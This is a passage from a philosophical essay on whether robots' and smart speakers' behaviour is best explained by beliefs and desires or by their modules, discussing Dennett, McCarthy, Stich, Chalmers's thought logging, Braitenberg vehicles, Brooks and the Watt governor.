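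Goals can also conflict. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess learns which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, whom her lover will marry if he opens that door. She signals to him which door to open. Newell argued that we might be unable to tell which door she chose even if we knew everything she knew and wanted.

He called this incompleteness "radical", meaning that whole ranges of behaviour may have no explanation at the knowledge level. The knowledge level is good for predicting that someone will find the way to their own bedroom, but bad for predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, which requires knowing something about how their memory works.

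Newell matched his knowledge level with Dennett's intentional stance, and his symbol level with what he called Dennett's "subpersonal stance", which Dennett had illustrated with flow diagrams of AI programs. But Newell held that a computer has its levels whether or not anyone describes it in those terms, and he thought Dennett had made them depend too much on the observer.

Newell said that the knowledge level assumes that states are about things without explaining how, and that part of the explanation lies at the symbol level, where symbols designate things outside the system. This supports Larghi and Datteri's view that someone can ascribe states that are about something without ascribing beliefs and desires. But it also means that Newell and Dennett were both familiar with this kind of description decades earlier, so Larghi and Datteri's contribution is the suggestion that people like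 John use it too.

### What John has to believe exists

Dennett thought the two projects in *Three Kinds* were about different sorts of thing. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful in calculations although nobody expects to find one by taking an object apart. The states in sub-personal psychology, by contrast, are supposed to be real items that have effects. If John's explanation is of this second sort, he has to accept that there is a text somewhere in the speaker.

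People can use an explanation without fully believing it. Datteri's group distinguishes *believing* a claim about a robot's mind from merely *accepting* it, which might help explain why some people deny that robots have minds but still treat them as if they did. However, in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, Datteri (2025) doubts that ascribing a mental state involves as little commitment as many researchers assume. He argues that, on a plausible reading of the terms, it isn't clear how someone could "attribute" a mental state without "ontological commitment".

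Datteri lists several possible views about a robot's mental states, modelled loosely on positions in the philosophy of science. A realist about the vacuum cleaner thinks it really has beliefs, while a fictionalist treats them as part of a useful story. An agnostic takes no view on whether they exist. A reductionist may say the beliefs exist but are only states of the electronics. He treats instrumentalism separately, as a view about what we can know or what explanations are for, not about what exists.

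Larghi and Datteri discuss the same issue for folk-cognitivism in their 2025 Italian article. John could also be a fictionalist about modules, finding it helpful to imagine a transcription stage without believing that the speaker has one. However, typing the request makes sense as a test only if the speaker handles speech and typing differently at some point, so he can't treat the whole model as fiction and still trust the test.

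### What depends on the classification

Larghi moved the folk-cognitivist stance into the design stance without having to change John's mental model, in which there is still a recording, a text and a search. Whether John's stance is new or a richer version of an old one depends mainly on how broadly we use "design stance", and Datteri complains that the literature defines Dennett's stances rather vaguely. Larghi's 2025 label seems better, since Dennett's design stance already involved dividing machines into functional parts, at least some of which handled information.

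It matters more whether John assumes that the speaker is rational, because that assumption misleads him when its program is badly written. It also matters whether he thinks the speaker has a text inside it, because if he does, he can ask whether the text was accurate and look for it in the log. Researchers also need to know both things, because if they count every answer that doesn't mention beliefs and desires as non-mentalistic, they will group John with the owner who only knows what the mute button does.

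The parts of an answer may also need to be classified separately. Dänzer, in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, argues that Dennett's distinction applies first to descriptive statements and only derivatively to explanations. This allows mixed explanations, such as "The speaker thought I wanted Dylan because it transcribed 'Rihanna' as 'Johanna'". This example explains what the whole speaker thought by what one of its modules did.

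Some philosophers would object to such mixed explanations when the subject is a person. Hornsby, in *Personal and sub-personal*, defends Dennett's early view, which he later gave up, that the personal level is autonomous, and argues that we can see mental causation only at that level. But John is explaining a smart speaker rather than a person. He can use the belief to predict that it will play more Dylan, and the transcription to work out that he should say "Rihanna" more clearly next time.

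## Can module explanations replace belief and desire?

John could say the smart speaker played the wrong song because of what it thought he wanted, or because of how one of its modules transcribed his words. If he knew exactly how every module worked, would he still have any reason to mention what the speaker thought? Philosophers debated this question about human minds decades before smart speakers existed, and they meant different things by "replace".

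### Three meanings of "replace"

Some people claim that we can *translate* anything true we say about what a robot believes or wants into statements about its modules and representations, without loss. On this view, an owner who says that the vacuum cleaner believes the docking station is in the kitchen is right, but could have said the same thing by describing the robot's modules and representations.

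Others want to *eliminate* belief-desire talk because they think it is false, the same reason chemists stopped ascribing phlogiston to firewood. This view is incompatible with translation, because restating a false sentence as a true one changes its meaning.

A more modest claim is that people use the two vocabularies to answer different questions. An owner who wants to know where the robot is heading may do best to ask what it believes and wants, while an engineer who wants to know why it missed the station by 2 metres needs to know what its modules did. Module explanations would then replace belief-desire explanations only for some purposes.

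### How far translation gets

If a robot has a map, it looks easy to translate statements about its beliefs into statements about its modules and representations. Suppose the kitchen spans 5 to 9 metres east and 0 to 4 metres north on the map. "The robot believes that the station is in the kitchen" then becomes "the stored position of the station, (x, y), satisfies 5 ≤ x ≤ 9 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 4, and the planner uses that position".

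John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, considered definitions of this kind in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He wrote that if we know how a machine is built, we can define a predicate B(s, p), which is true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. But he called such a definition ad hoc, because it works for only one machine. For example, the inequalities above don't apply to a vacuum cleaner that follows an infrared beam, because it has no stored position.

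McCarthy thought it was impossible to give a general definition of belief, B(W, M, s, p), that would cover any machine M in any world W. He instead proposed a test for ad hoc definitions. A particular B is a good notion of belief for M in W if the beliefs it ascribes match our ideas of what M would believe, whether or not those beliefs are true.

This is a problem for translating "believes" into terms of modules and representations. We can replace the word for one robot after another, but to check each replacement we have to compare it with what we would ordinarily say the robot believes, so we still need the ordinary notion of belief.

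### An argument for doing without beliefs

The case for replacement has a short form that doesn't depend on translating anything:

1. The modules of a robot's control system produce its behaviour.
2. To explain behaviour, it is enough to cite what produces it.
3. So we can explain the robot's behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires.

For a robot with modules, premise 1 is hard to deny, but premise 2 is too strong. The transistors in the processor also produce the behaviour, so by the same reasoning we could do without the localiser and the planner. A defender of modules will probably answer that two robots can run the same planner on different processors, and that a list of transistors would leave out what the robots have in common. A defender of beliefs can make the same reply about robots with different planners.

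Even if we don't need to mention a robot's beliefs to explain what it did, it doesn't follow that the robot has none. Eliminativists, who say that there are no beliefs or desires, need a further argument.

### Stich and Churchland against belief

Stephen Stich proposed a *syntactic theory of the mind* in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). Under this theory, psychologists explain behaviour by the form of internal states and the causal links between them, leaving out what the states mean. A computer already works like this in one respect. The vacuum cleaner's planner gets (5, 0) when it subtracts (1, 2) from (6, 2), whatever the numbers stand for.

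Stich argued for leaving meaning out of psychological explanations, using the example of Mrs T, an elderly woman who was losing her memory. When asked what had happened to President McKinley, she would say that he was assassinated, but she could no longer say whether he was dead. Folk psychology gives us no clear answer about whether she believed that he had been assassinated. In a syntactic theory, we could say that one state was still there but had lost its links to many others. Stich thought that we ascribe contents to others partly by how much they resemble us, which would make content a poor tool for studying small children, people with brain damage and, presumably, robots.

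The syntactic theory leaves out content, so it rules out explanations that appeal to error. When the robot stopped 2 metres past its station, the explanation was that the localiser's estimate of the robot's position was wrong by 2 metres. Without content, an estimate can't be wrong. We could still predict every turn of the wheels, but we couldn't state the rule that the robot reaches the station when its representations are accurate and otherwise misses by the sum of their errors and the error in the drive. Stich's theory would therefore replace John's explanation of the wrong song as well, because John relies on the text being wrong about what he said.

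Stich also argued, in Horgan and Woodward's summary, that a mature cognitive psychology might contain no states identifiable as beliefs or desires, in which case folk psychology would be radically false. He took seriously the possibility that separate systems in the mind control what we say and what we do, each with its own stored information, whereas in folk psychology the same belief guides both.

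Suppose a robot vacuum's phone app reads a new map that shows the docking station in the hall, while the robot's planner still uses an old copy that shows it in the kitchen. If someone asked where the robot believes the station is, we could defend either answer. An engineer can simply report that there are two copies of the map and say which module uses each.

Paul Churchland made a broader argument in 1981. As Horgan and Woodward report it, he argued that folk psychology is at least twenty-five centuries old and that nobody deliberately developed it to fit what the natural sciences tell us about human beings, so there is little reason to think it is true. Churchland added that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, or how we catch a ball. He expected neuroscience to replace it.

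Churchland's work offers only awkward support for module explanations. He distrusted functional descriptions because they can protect a bad theory, and he imagined an alchemist defending the "spirits" in metals by redefining them as functional states. His argument from the age of folk psychology also applies poorly to robots. We have to discover whether brains contain anything like beliefs, but an engineer can read a robot's program and see whether it stores the position of the station.

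### What would count as finding no beliefs?

Suppose we open the beam-following robot and find no map. Whether this shows that the robot doesn't believe the station is in the kitchen depends on what an owner who ascribes that belief is committed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "heavy-duty" readings of folk psychology, on which beliefs are inner items that cause behaviour, from "light-duty" ones, on which people can ascribe beliefs without any such commitment. The missing map counts strongly against the owner's claim on a heavy-duty reading but hardly matters on a light-duty one.

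Bogdan argues that commonsense psychology is a practice of gathering, using and sharing information about one another, not an early scientific theory of the mind. If he is right, people who ascribe beliefs make no claim about how the mind is built, so discoveries about its architecture can neither confirm nor refute what they say. Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* likewise defends a reading of folk psychology that findings about architecture can't overturn.

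On a light-duty reading, a robot can have a belief even if nothing inside the robot corresponds to it. This protects beliefs from elimination but makes them less useful as causes, because an owner can't cite the belief as the inner event that made the wheels turn.

Fodor took the heavy-duty view and thought that explanations of behaviour would still include beliefs. For him, to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content that plays the role beliefs play in the system. A desire is a representation that plays a different role. (He would not have put beliefs in his own sealed-off modules.) If beliefs are representations of this sort, premise 1 gives no reason to drop them, because the modules produce the behaviour partly by using them.

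Dennett's counterexample is a chess program that a rival program's designer criticised by saying it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful, but no line or stored sentence in the program had that content. The tendency was the combined effect of many other rules. Fodor would not count this as a belief that causes moves, since nothing in the program represents it, but Dennett would count it. The beam-following robot seems to be a similar case.

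Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher who worked on AI, preferred to start from the architecture. In *The Mind as a Control System* (1993), he described a mind as many coexisting informational and control substates that affect one another. Some are belief-like, meaning that the environment tends to change them until they fit it. Others are desire-like, meaning that they tend to make the system change the environment until it fits them. In a thermostat, the bend of the metal strip is belief-like and the position of the dial is desire-like.

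Some substates are neither belief-like nor desire-like. The vacuum cleaner's estimate of 14 per cent charge is belief-like, and its current task of docking is desire-like. But its 15 per cent threshold is neither, because it doesn't track anything and the robot isn't trying to bring its battery to 15 per cent. Sloman expected knowledge of architectures to give us more and better mental concepts, as knowledge of atoms gave chemists better ways to sort substances. The new concepts would replace the old ones gradually, and some old words would survive with more precise meanings.

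### The pattern that module descriptions miss

Pylyshyn gave an example in *Computation and Cognition* of what we lose when we leave beliefs and desires out of an explanation. A pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a telephone, and dials 9 and then 1. We predict confidently that the next digit will be 1. The pedestrian might instead have heard the crash or learnt of it from a passer-by, and might dial with either hand. In each case they call because they know there is an emergency and want help, and the cases have nothing physical in common that would explain the call.

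Dennett makes much the same point with a stockbroker who could place the same order with countless different finger movements. The general argument is that if systems with different internal workings behave alike because of what they know and want, explaining each system separately leaves out why they behave alike.

Pylyshyn was arguing mainly against purely physical explanations. He accepted explanations that cite representations and the processes that use them, as one level of explanation among several. His example therefore counts against module explanations only when different modules produce the same behaviour. A pair of vacuum cleaners can show how often that matters.

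### Two vacuum cleaners

The map robot stores the position of its docking station. The beam robot has no map and steers towards an infrared signal from the station. Suppose the signal reaches every room unless something blocks it. On an ordinary evening, both robots run low on battery, turn right and drive to the kitchen. We can explain the behaviour of both by saying that each wants to recharge and believes that the station is in the kitchen.

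Then the owner changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Map robot | Beam robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | drives to the kitchen | drives to the kitchen |
| Station moved to the hall overnight | drives to the kitchen | drives to the hall |
| Station in the kitchen, suitcase blocks the signal | drives to the kitchen | wanders about |
| Robot carried to another room while switched off | sets off in the wrong direction | drives to the kitchen |

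In the last case, the map robot starts from its old position estimate and has not yet corrected it.

The belief-desire explanation would have led us to predict the same behaviour from both robots in every row. After watching them, we can add that the beam robot "found out" about the move and the map robot didn't, but that is too late to help with prediction, and we still can't predict from it what either robot will do when a suitcase blocks the signal. We could have worked out the whole table in advance from the two module explanations.

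A defender of folk psychology could fairly reply that everyday talk about minds isn't limited to "believes" and "wants". We can also say that the map robot *remembers* where the station is while the beam robot *sees* it, and anyone who knows the difference between remembering and seeing can predict most of what the table lists. Dennett could add that his rule for ascribing beliefs already takes account of what a system's experience makes available to it. That is true, but to apply the rule we have to find out what the robot's sensors detect and what it stores, which means we have already begun to explain the robot by its parts.

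The test counts against translating talk of belief into talk of modules. The same sentence about belief was equally useful for both robots on the ordinary evening, but a stored position makes it true of the map robot, and nothing similar makes it true of the beam robot. On a heavy-duty reading of the sentence, an eliminativist can say it was always false of the beam robot. This is harder to say of the map robot, because it has a state that represents the station's position, and that state still guided the robot when it was wrong after the move.

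Someone who favours replacement can reply that the pattern isn't lost, because "both robots can find their station when their batteries are low" covers the ordinary evening just as well, and it describes a shared capacity without mentioning beliefs. I think we must concede this for robots that only dock, where Pylyshyn's argument has little force.

The case for explaining a robot by its beliefs and desires gets stronger as the robot does more. If the map robot stores ten places and can perform four tasks with each (go there, clean there, stay away, and wait there), it has 10 × 4 = 40 possible errands. An observer can predict all forty from fourteen facts: where the robot takes each of the ten places to be, and what each of the four tasks involves. If one map entry changes, the observer only has to revise one belief attributed to the robot to predict the four affected errands correctly. The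 same fourteen facts would also work for another robot that stored its places in a completely different format. The beam robot has only one place and one task, so an observer gains nothing by separating what it believes from what it wants.

### When McCarthy would ascribe beliefs

McCarthy distinguished between when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine and when it is useful. It is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thought that even a thermostat could have one of three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. Ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for simple machines like this, whose structure we know, but most useful for machines whose structure we know very incompletely.

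McCarthy considered a program whose complete listing we have. We could predict everything it does by simulation, without any concept of belief, but he still gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it. The program's current state may be hard to observe. Simulating the program and its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. Some general statements about its behaviour don't follow from any finite number of simulations. The beliefs may be easier to understand than the listing, and they are likely to be close to what the designer had in mind. They may also be the best way to say how one program differs from another.

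All six concern the limits of what we can find out and work with. They don't support the idea that the listing leaves something out, so an eliminativist with unlimited time could ignore them. But nobody has unlimited time, and McCarthy's remarks on debugging describe how people divide the work. A programmer may first diagnose the fault as a false belief, then look at the details only far enough to see how the program represents that belief and what caused it. With the map robot, the programmer would guess from its drive to the kitchen that it is wrong about where the station is, then check one map entry.

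McCarthy's treatment of "what if" questions also distinguishes the two vacuum cleaners. He held that a sentence such as "If the robot had believed that the station was in the hall, it would have gone there" has a definite meaning within a theory that lets us change one quantity and keep the others fixed. In his example, u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. Within the theory, if x had been 2, u would have been 5, though outside the theory a change in x might have changed y too.

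In the map robot, an engineer can make exactly the change the sentence describes by editing only the entry for the station. The beam robot has no such entry. To make it go to the hall, the engineer would have to move the station or fake its signal, which changes the robot's surroundings rather than its stored states. So the sentence is true of both robots within the belief-desire theory, but only the map robot has a part that corresponds to the belief.

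### Modules that programmers call "beliefs"

Some designers put the belief-desire vocabulary into the software itself. In a *belief-desire-intention architecture*, or BDI architecture, the control system has separate stores for "beliefs", "goals" and "intentions", together with a library of plans. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed the approach in the 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning. A typical program repeats a cycle:

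1. It updates the belief store from the sensors.
2. It searches the library for plans that serve a current goal and whose conditions match the belief store.
3. It selects one of these plans and adds it to the intentions.
4. It carries out the next step of an intention.

A BDI vacuum cleaner might store the beliefs "charge is 14" and "station is in the kitchen", the goal "recharge", and a plan for reaching that goal: if the station is in room X, go to room X and dock. The plan is Datteri's room rule written as a line of code. For this robot, an explanation by modules and an explanation by beliefs and desires use the same words, so the question of whether one can replace the other may seem to disappear.

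In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against being impressed by mental names for parts of a program. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to think that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood anything. If we rename a robot vacuum cleaner's belief store G0034, the robot drives to the kitchen exactly as before, so the name doesn't affect its behaviour.

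The name "belief store" can still be informative. If it is accurate, the sensors keep the store up to date, any plan can use its contents, and the same entry can serve different goals. An engineer can check all of this. If only the screen on the robot's lid read the store, and the plans used a separate list, "station is in the hall" could stay in the store for weeks while the robot drove to the kitchen. Once the engineer has checked the connections, they explain the robot's behaviour, and "belief" is a short way of referring to them.

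*Leaving belief behind* (Stich, 1986) sets a stricter standard. The word "belief" gets its ordinary meaning from folk psychology, so theorists who use it for something quite different are not talking about beliefs. Many BDI programs are borderline by this standard. Suppose a robot's store contains "a bin is in front of the station", but no rule connects this with whether the way to the station is clear, so the robot drives into the bin. We would have the same trouble deciding whether the robot believed the bin was there as we had with Mrs T. It is more useful to know that the entry was present but the rule was missing.

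"Intention" may be the most informative of the three labels. Suppose two robot vacuum cleaners with the same beliefs and goals pass some spilt flour on their way to recharge. One finishes what it has started, while the other reconsiders its plans whenever its beliefs change and stops to clean. We can't predict this difference from their beliefs and goals. Bratman thought that human intentions also settle a matter, so that we don't have to reopen it at every step.

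The names can also make people look in the wrong place. If a fixed setting in the motion controller slows the robot down on carpet, the owner may reasonably say that the robot thinks carpets are difficult. But nothing in the belief store is about carpets being difficult, just as nothing in Dennett's chess program was about getting the queen out early. A store designed for beliefs need not contain every belief that an observer would find it useful to ascribe to the robot.

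### Chalmers on interpreting AI systems

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should look for propositional attitudes inside AI systems whose designers never put them there. He is concerned with *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain what AI systems do by their internal mechanisms. Much of this work looks for concepts, such as a pattern of activity in a language model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers thinks that concepts are not enough, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

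To explain a system's behaviour, we also need to know whether it believes a proposition or has it as a goal. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or have one as its goal, and the difference matters for safety. Likewise, in the vacuum cleaner, "the robot is at (6, 2)" could be the localiser's estimate or the planner's target, and the robot behaves differently in each case.

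Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term aim. A thought logger would use the facts about a system's computations, and if necessary its environment, to list the system's attitudes over time. In his example, a chess player's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

He calls these states *generalized propositional attitudes*, which needn't be beliefs and desires in the full human sense. They include map-like representations, and a thermostat can have them, for example by representing the temperature as 60 degrees and aiming for 70. Using this broader category avoids the dispute about whether machines have minds. The vacuum cleaner's map entry and current task both qualify, so his proposal is closer to module explanations than the word "propositional" suggests. Chalmers's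 talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* similarly describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

Chalmers considers the objection that we could predict an AI system from its algorithm alone. He replies that such an explanation might be too hard for people to follow, would not tell us why the system acted, and might miss generalisations. The example of the two vacuum cleaners supports the point about generalisations only for systems that can combine their information with many goals. Whether an algorithmic explanation tells us why the system acted depends on what we are asking. "Because the map entry was out of date" is a good answer to why the robot went to the kitchen, and it mentions no desire. But Chalmers accepts that there are usually several good explanations of the same thing, and that an algorithmic one will often predict better. He argues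 that the algorithmic and belief-desire vocabularies answer different questions, and he objects only to dropping one of them.

Researchers have made some progress with belief-like states. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read the state of the board from the network's activity. When they altered the activity so that a black tile read as white, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. The altered state therefore affected its behaviour, as a map entry does. But each probe tests for a proposition that a researcher has already thought of, and Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals, which a belief-desire explanation also needs.

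*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) takes up his proposal differently, by calculating how strongly each neuron counts for or against a proposition. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, one neuron might count with strength 2.36 for the proposition that the image shows a 3. The explanation then includes propositions, but a reason to think that the image shows a 3 is not yet a belief that it does, let alone a goal.

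### Is there one correct list of attitudes?

An engineer might object that a thought log omits differences that matter. Chalmers admits that a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, which would make a complete log infinite, so he suggests restricting it to active or important attitudes. But one robot might store "the station is in the kitchen or the hall", while another stores "the station is in the kitchen" and infers the rest when asked. A log that lists the belief about the kitchen or the hall for both robots hides this difference. Correcting the second robot's stored entry may also change its answer about the two rooms, whereas we would have to correct a separate entry to change the first robot's answer.

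Chalmers has a partial answer, because he also suggests *mechanism logging*, which would record the mechanism responsible for each attitude. Because the log would then include a module explanation, it would distinguish these robots, and it would also distinguish the map robot from the beam robot before anyone moved the station.

There may also be no single correct log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, applies an old problem from the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. If a system's attitudes are whichever ones best make sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may do so equally well. The logger's output would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

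Suppose, for example, that a robot drives to the kitchen whenever the probability that the charging station is there, multiplied by the value of recharging, exceeds the penalty for making the trip. Let the penalty be 3.

- With a probability of 0.8 and a value of 10, the product is 8, so the robot goes.
- With a probability of 0.4 and a value of 20, the product is also 8, so the robot goes.

A robot that is confident the charging station is in the kitchen and cares moderately about recharging makes the same choice about going there as a doubtful robot that cares a great deal, however long the trip is. Observing more of their behaviour can distinguish them. If the station must be in either the kitchen or the hall, and the trips are equally long, the confident robot tries the kitchen first, while the doubtful one starts with the hall because it gives the hall a probability of 0.6.

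An engineer could also read the stored probability, and Chalmers wants interpreters to use such internal facts. He follows the philosopher David Lewis, who allowed the interpreter to know everything physical about a person, whereas Davidson allowed only behaviour. According to the abstract, internal organisation may not settle the matter either. For a robot with a documented program, it settles at least this case, because the number 0.8 is in memory and 0.4 is not. Whether the number is about the station, its signal or a spot on the floor remains as open as it was for Shea and Egan. That uncertainty affects module explanations that mention content as well as belief-desire explanations.

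## Robots that resist decomposition

The vacuum cleaner's programmers gave it a map and wrote down what the numbers in it mean. Some robots have nothing like a map inside, and others contain billions of numbers whose meanings nobody chose.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary toy vehicles. One of the simplest has two wheels, each with its own motor, and two light sensors at the front, one on each side. A wire connects each sensor to one of the motors, which runs faster when the sensor receives more light.

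Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor reads 4. If each wire runs to the motor on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, toward it. Once the vehicle faces the lamp, both sensors read the same, so it drives straight ahead, speeding up as the light gets stronger, until it hits the lamp.

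Braitenberg also considered wires that slow the motors down. In the table, a motor on such a wire runs at 10 minus the reading.

| Wires | Effect of light on the motor | Left wheel | Right wheel | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | speeds it up | 6 | 4 | turns away from the lamp |
| Crossed | speeds it up | 4 | 6 | turns towards the lamp and hits it |
| Straight | slows it down | 4 | 6 | turns towards the lamp and stops near it |
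| Crossed | slows it down | 6 | 4 | turns away and speeds up |

Braitenberg playfully called the first vehicle a coward and the second aggressive. He wrote that the third loves the lamp, and that the fourth is an explorer. (Researchers have since shown robots of this kind to children to find out how they explain them.)

These descriptions predict the vehicles' behaviour well until something unusual happens. Suppose we tape over the left sensor of the aggressive vehicle. That sensor drives the right wheel, so the wheel stops and the vehicle circles to the right for as long as its other sensor gets any light. If we thought the vehicle wanted to hit the lamp, we might have expected it to turn until its good sensor found the lamp, and then attack.

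The vehicle doesn't store the lamp's position, and it stops if the lamp goes out. We could still describe it in terms of modules. Faith, in *In Defence of Functional Analysis*, points out that the two sensors could count as an input module that passes a representation, the state of the two wires, to an output module, the motors. Faith compares this description to giving the temperature of a few molecules of gas, which is well defined, though we learn more by following the molecules. The wires are much like the thermostat's metal strip.

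Braitenberg drew the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention" from his vehicles. It is easy to build a small machine and watch what it does, but much harder to work out what is inside a machine by watching it. Many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour, so you can't tell which one is there by watching. Braitenberg thought that people who guess usually imagine something too complicated.

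Faith borrows an example of this from Douglas Hofstadter. A shared computer works well until about 35 people are using it and then becomes terribly slow, because it spends so much time switching between users that it has hardly any left for their work. The number 35 isn't stored anywhere in the machine, although an observer might suspect that some part of it counts the users and limits its speed.

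### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built real robots on similar principles. His *subsumption architecture* (1986) divides a robot vertically into whole skills, stacked in layers. In an early robot, the lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things. The second made it wander by choosing a new heading every ten seconds or so, and the third looked for distant places and steered towards them. Higher layers could override lower ones, but if the top layer broke, the robot could still wander without hitting anything.

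Such a robot is quite easy to divide into parts. Brooks's more controversial claim, in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), was that a robot should use the world as its own model. A stored description of a room can be out of date, but a robot that looks again gets the current facts. The beam-following vacuum cleaner had this advantage over the map robot when their owner moved the station.

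In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) took the idea seriously and summed it up as exchanging representation for control. He imagined an insect-like robot that feeds on sugar, flees slow predators and stops short of obstacles. Its designer has already wired in which activity overrides which, so the situation determines what it does, even though it seems to choose between goals. People may do something similar with a jigsaw puzzle, where finding a piece that fits depends mostly on knowing where to look.

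Kirsh's first objection is about the word "representation". Brooks's robots contain many wires whose messages vary with edges and other features of their surroundings. If that were enough for representation, Brooks would need representations too. Kirsh therefore thinks the real dispute is about *concepts*. A creature with the concept *red* can grasp that an apple is red and that paint might be red, so it can combine the concept with others and consider cases that aren't in front of it.

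Many ordinary activities seem to need this, including taking advice, leaving oneself reminders and imagining what would happen in a hypothetical situation. They can also be fast: Kirsh notes that a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds.

Suppose the owner tells the vacuum cleaner, "Stay out of the bedroom tomorrow morning." The robot can't sense tomorrow morning, and it may not be able to sense the bedroom from where it is. It now needs a state that stands for the bedroom and can be combined with "stay out" as well as with "clean". Kirsh is right about tasks like this one. But his argument leaves open how many of the things people and robots do are like this, and Brooks's robots did more without concepts than most researchers would have guessed.

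### When the surroundings do part of the work

In *Being There* (1997), the philosopher Andy Clark distinguished explaining a system by its components from explaining behaviour that emerges when the system interacts with its environment. One of his examples is a robot that follows walls by veering slightly to the right and turning a little to the left whenever its right side touches something.

Suppose the robot veers 2 degrees right with every step and turns 10 degrees left at each touch. Next to a wall, it touches the wall, turns away, drifts back over roughly five steps and touches it again, so it travels along the wall in small bounces. But no part of it detects walls or has the function of following them. On an empty floor, the same robot would drive in a circle, completing it in 360 ÷ 2 = 180 steps.

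If we divide only the robot into parts, we find two tendencies but no wall-following. To explain how the tendencies produce wall-following, we have to include the wall in the system. Functional decomposition in Cummins's sense allows this, because he never required the system to end at the robot's casing. Clark thought we need both kinds of explanation, since an engineer who wants to build or repair such a robot still needs to know what each part contributes.

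Tim van Gelder discussed a harder case in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995): the *governor* James Watt used to keep steam engines turning steadily while the load and the steam pressure varied. The engine drives a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine down again.

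An engineer could also build a device that controls the engine in steps, by measuring its speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. That device would have modules and representations, much like the vacuum cleaner. Van Gelder argued that Watt's governor has neither, because the engine's speed and the angle of the governor's arms continuously affect each other, without one part completing a step and passing the result to the next. He proposed describing the whole system with differential equations and thought that much of cognition might work in the same way.

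It is tempting to reply that the angle stands for the speed. If the spindle turns steadily at ω radians per second and the arms have length *l*, they settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

cos θ = g / (*l* ω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². With arms 0.3 metres long, the angle is about 48 degrees at 7 radians per second and 59 degrees at 8. Van Gelder had anticipated this. The correlation holds only when the engine runs steadily, and a correlation isn't enough for representation in any case. If the speed jumps from 7 to 8, the arms are still at 48 degrees for a moment.

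William Bechtel answered in 1998 that the angle of the arms does more than correlate with the engine's speed, because the valve uses the angle. Watt added the arms to make the speed available to the valve, so they stand in for the speed. On this view, the brief delay supports the representational account, because representations can be wrong, and during the delay the valve is set for a speed of 7 when the true speed is 8.

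I find Bechtel's reply persuasive, but it adds little to the explanation, because the equation already predicts the delay and there is hardly any processing between the arms and the valve for a representational account to explain. Bechtel's other point, that the governor can be decomposed into components with different jobs, matters more here. If someone removes the arms, we can predict that the valve will stay where it is and the engine will speed up whenever the load drops.

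Parts that serve as representations can also arise without a designer. Faith describes a small wheeled robot whose neural network Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved by artificial selection. They rewarded the network for moving around and avoiding obstacles, but the robot also had to return to a charging area in time to recharge. In the best network, the activity of one unit tracked the robot's distance from that area and peaked when the robot was there. Faith argues that selection and learning will often favour such units, because a robot that responds to what many situations have in common copes better with new ones.

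### A known chip as a test

The evolved network was small enough for people to inspect unit by unit. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how well the usual methods of neuroscience work on something larger. They treated a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors, as a brain, and three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They could record every transistor perfectly, and because engineers know how the chip works, they could check whether the methods gave the right answers.

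"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested whether each of three video games would still start on a simulated microprocessor when a single transistor was disabled. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the rest stopped only one or two. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might conclude that some cells are specific to Donkey Kong, one of the games. But the transistors in question belong to simple circuits, such as those that add two digits, which any program might use.

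Jonas and Kording also compared the transistors' switching with the brightness of the screen and found some that looked "tuned" to brightness, although their connection with it was very indirect. Another method, which summarises the activity of all the transistors in a few patterns, recovered signals related to the chip's clock and to whether it was reading from or writing to memory. But none of the methods revealed the chip's main organisation, in which registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit combines them, and other circuits decode each instruction and direct the rest.

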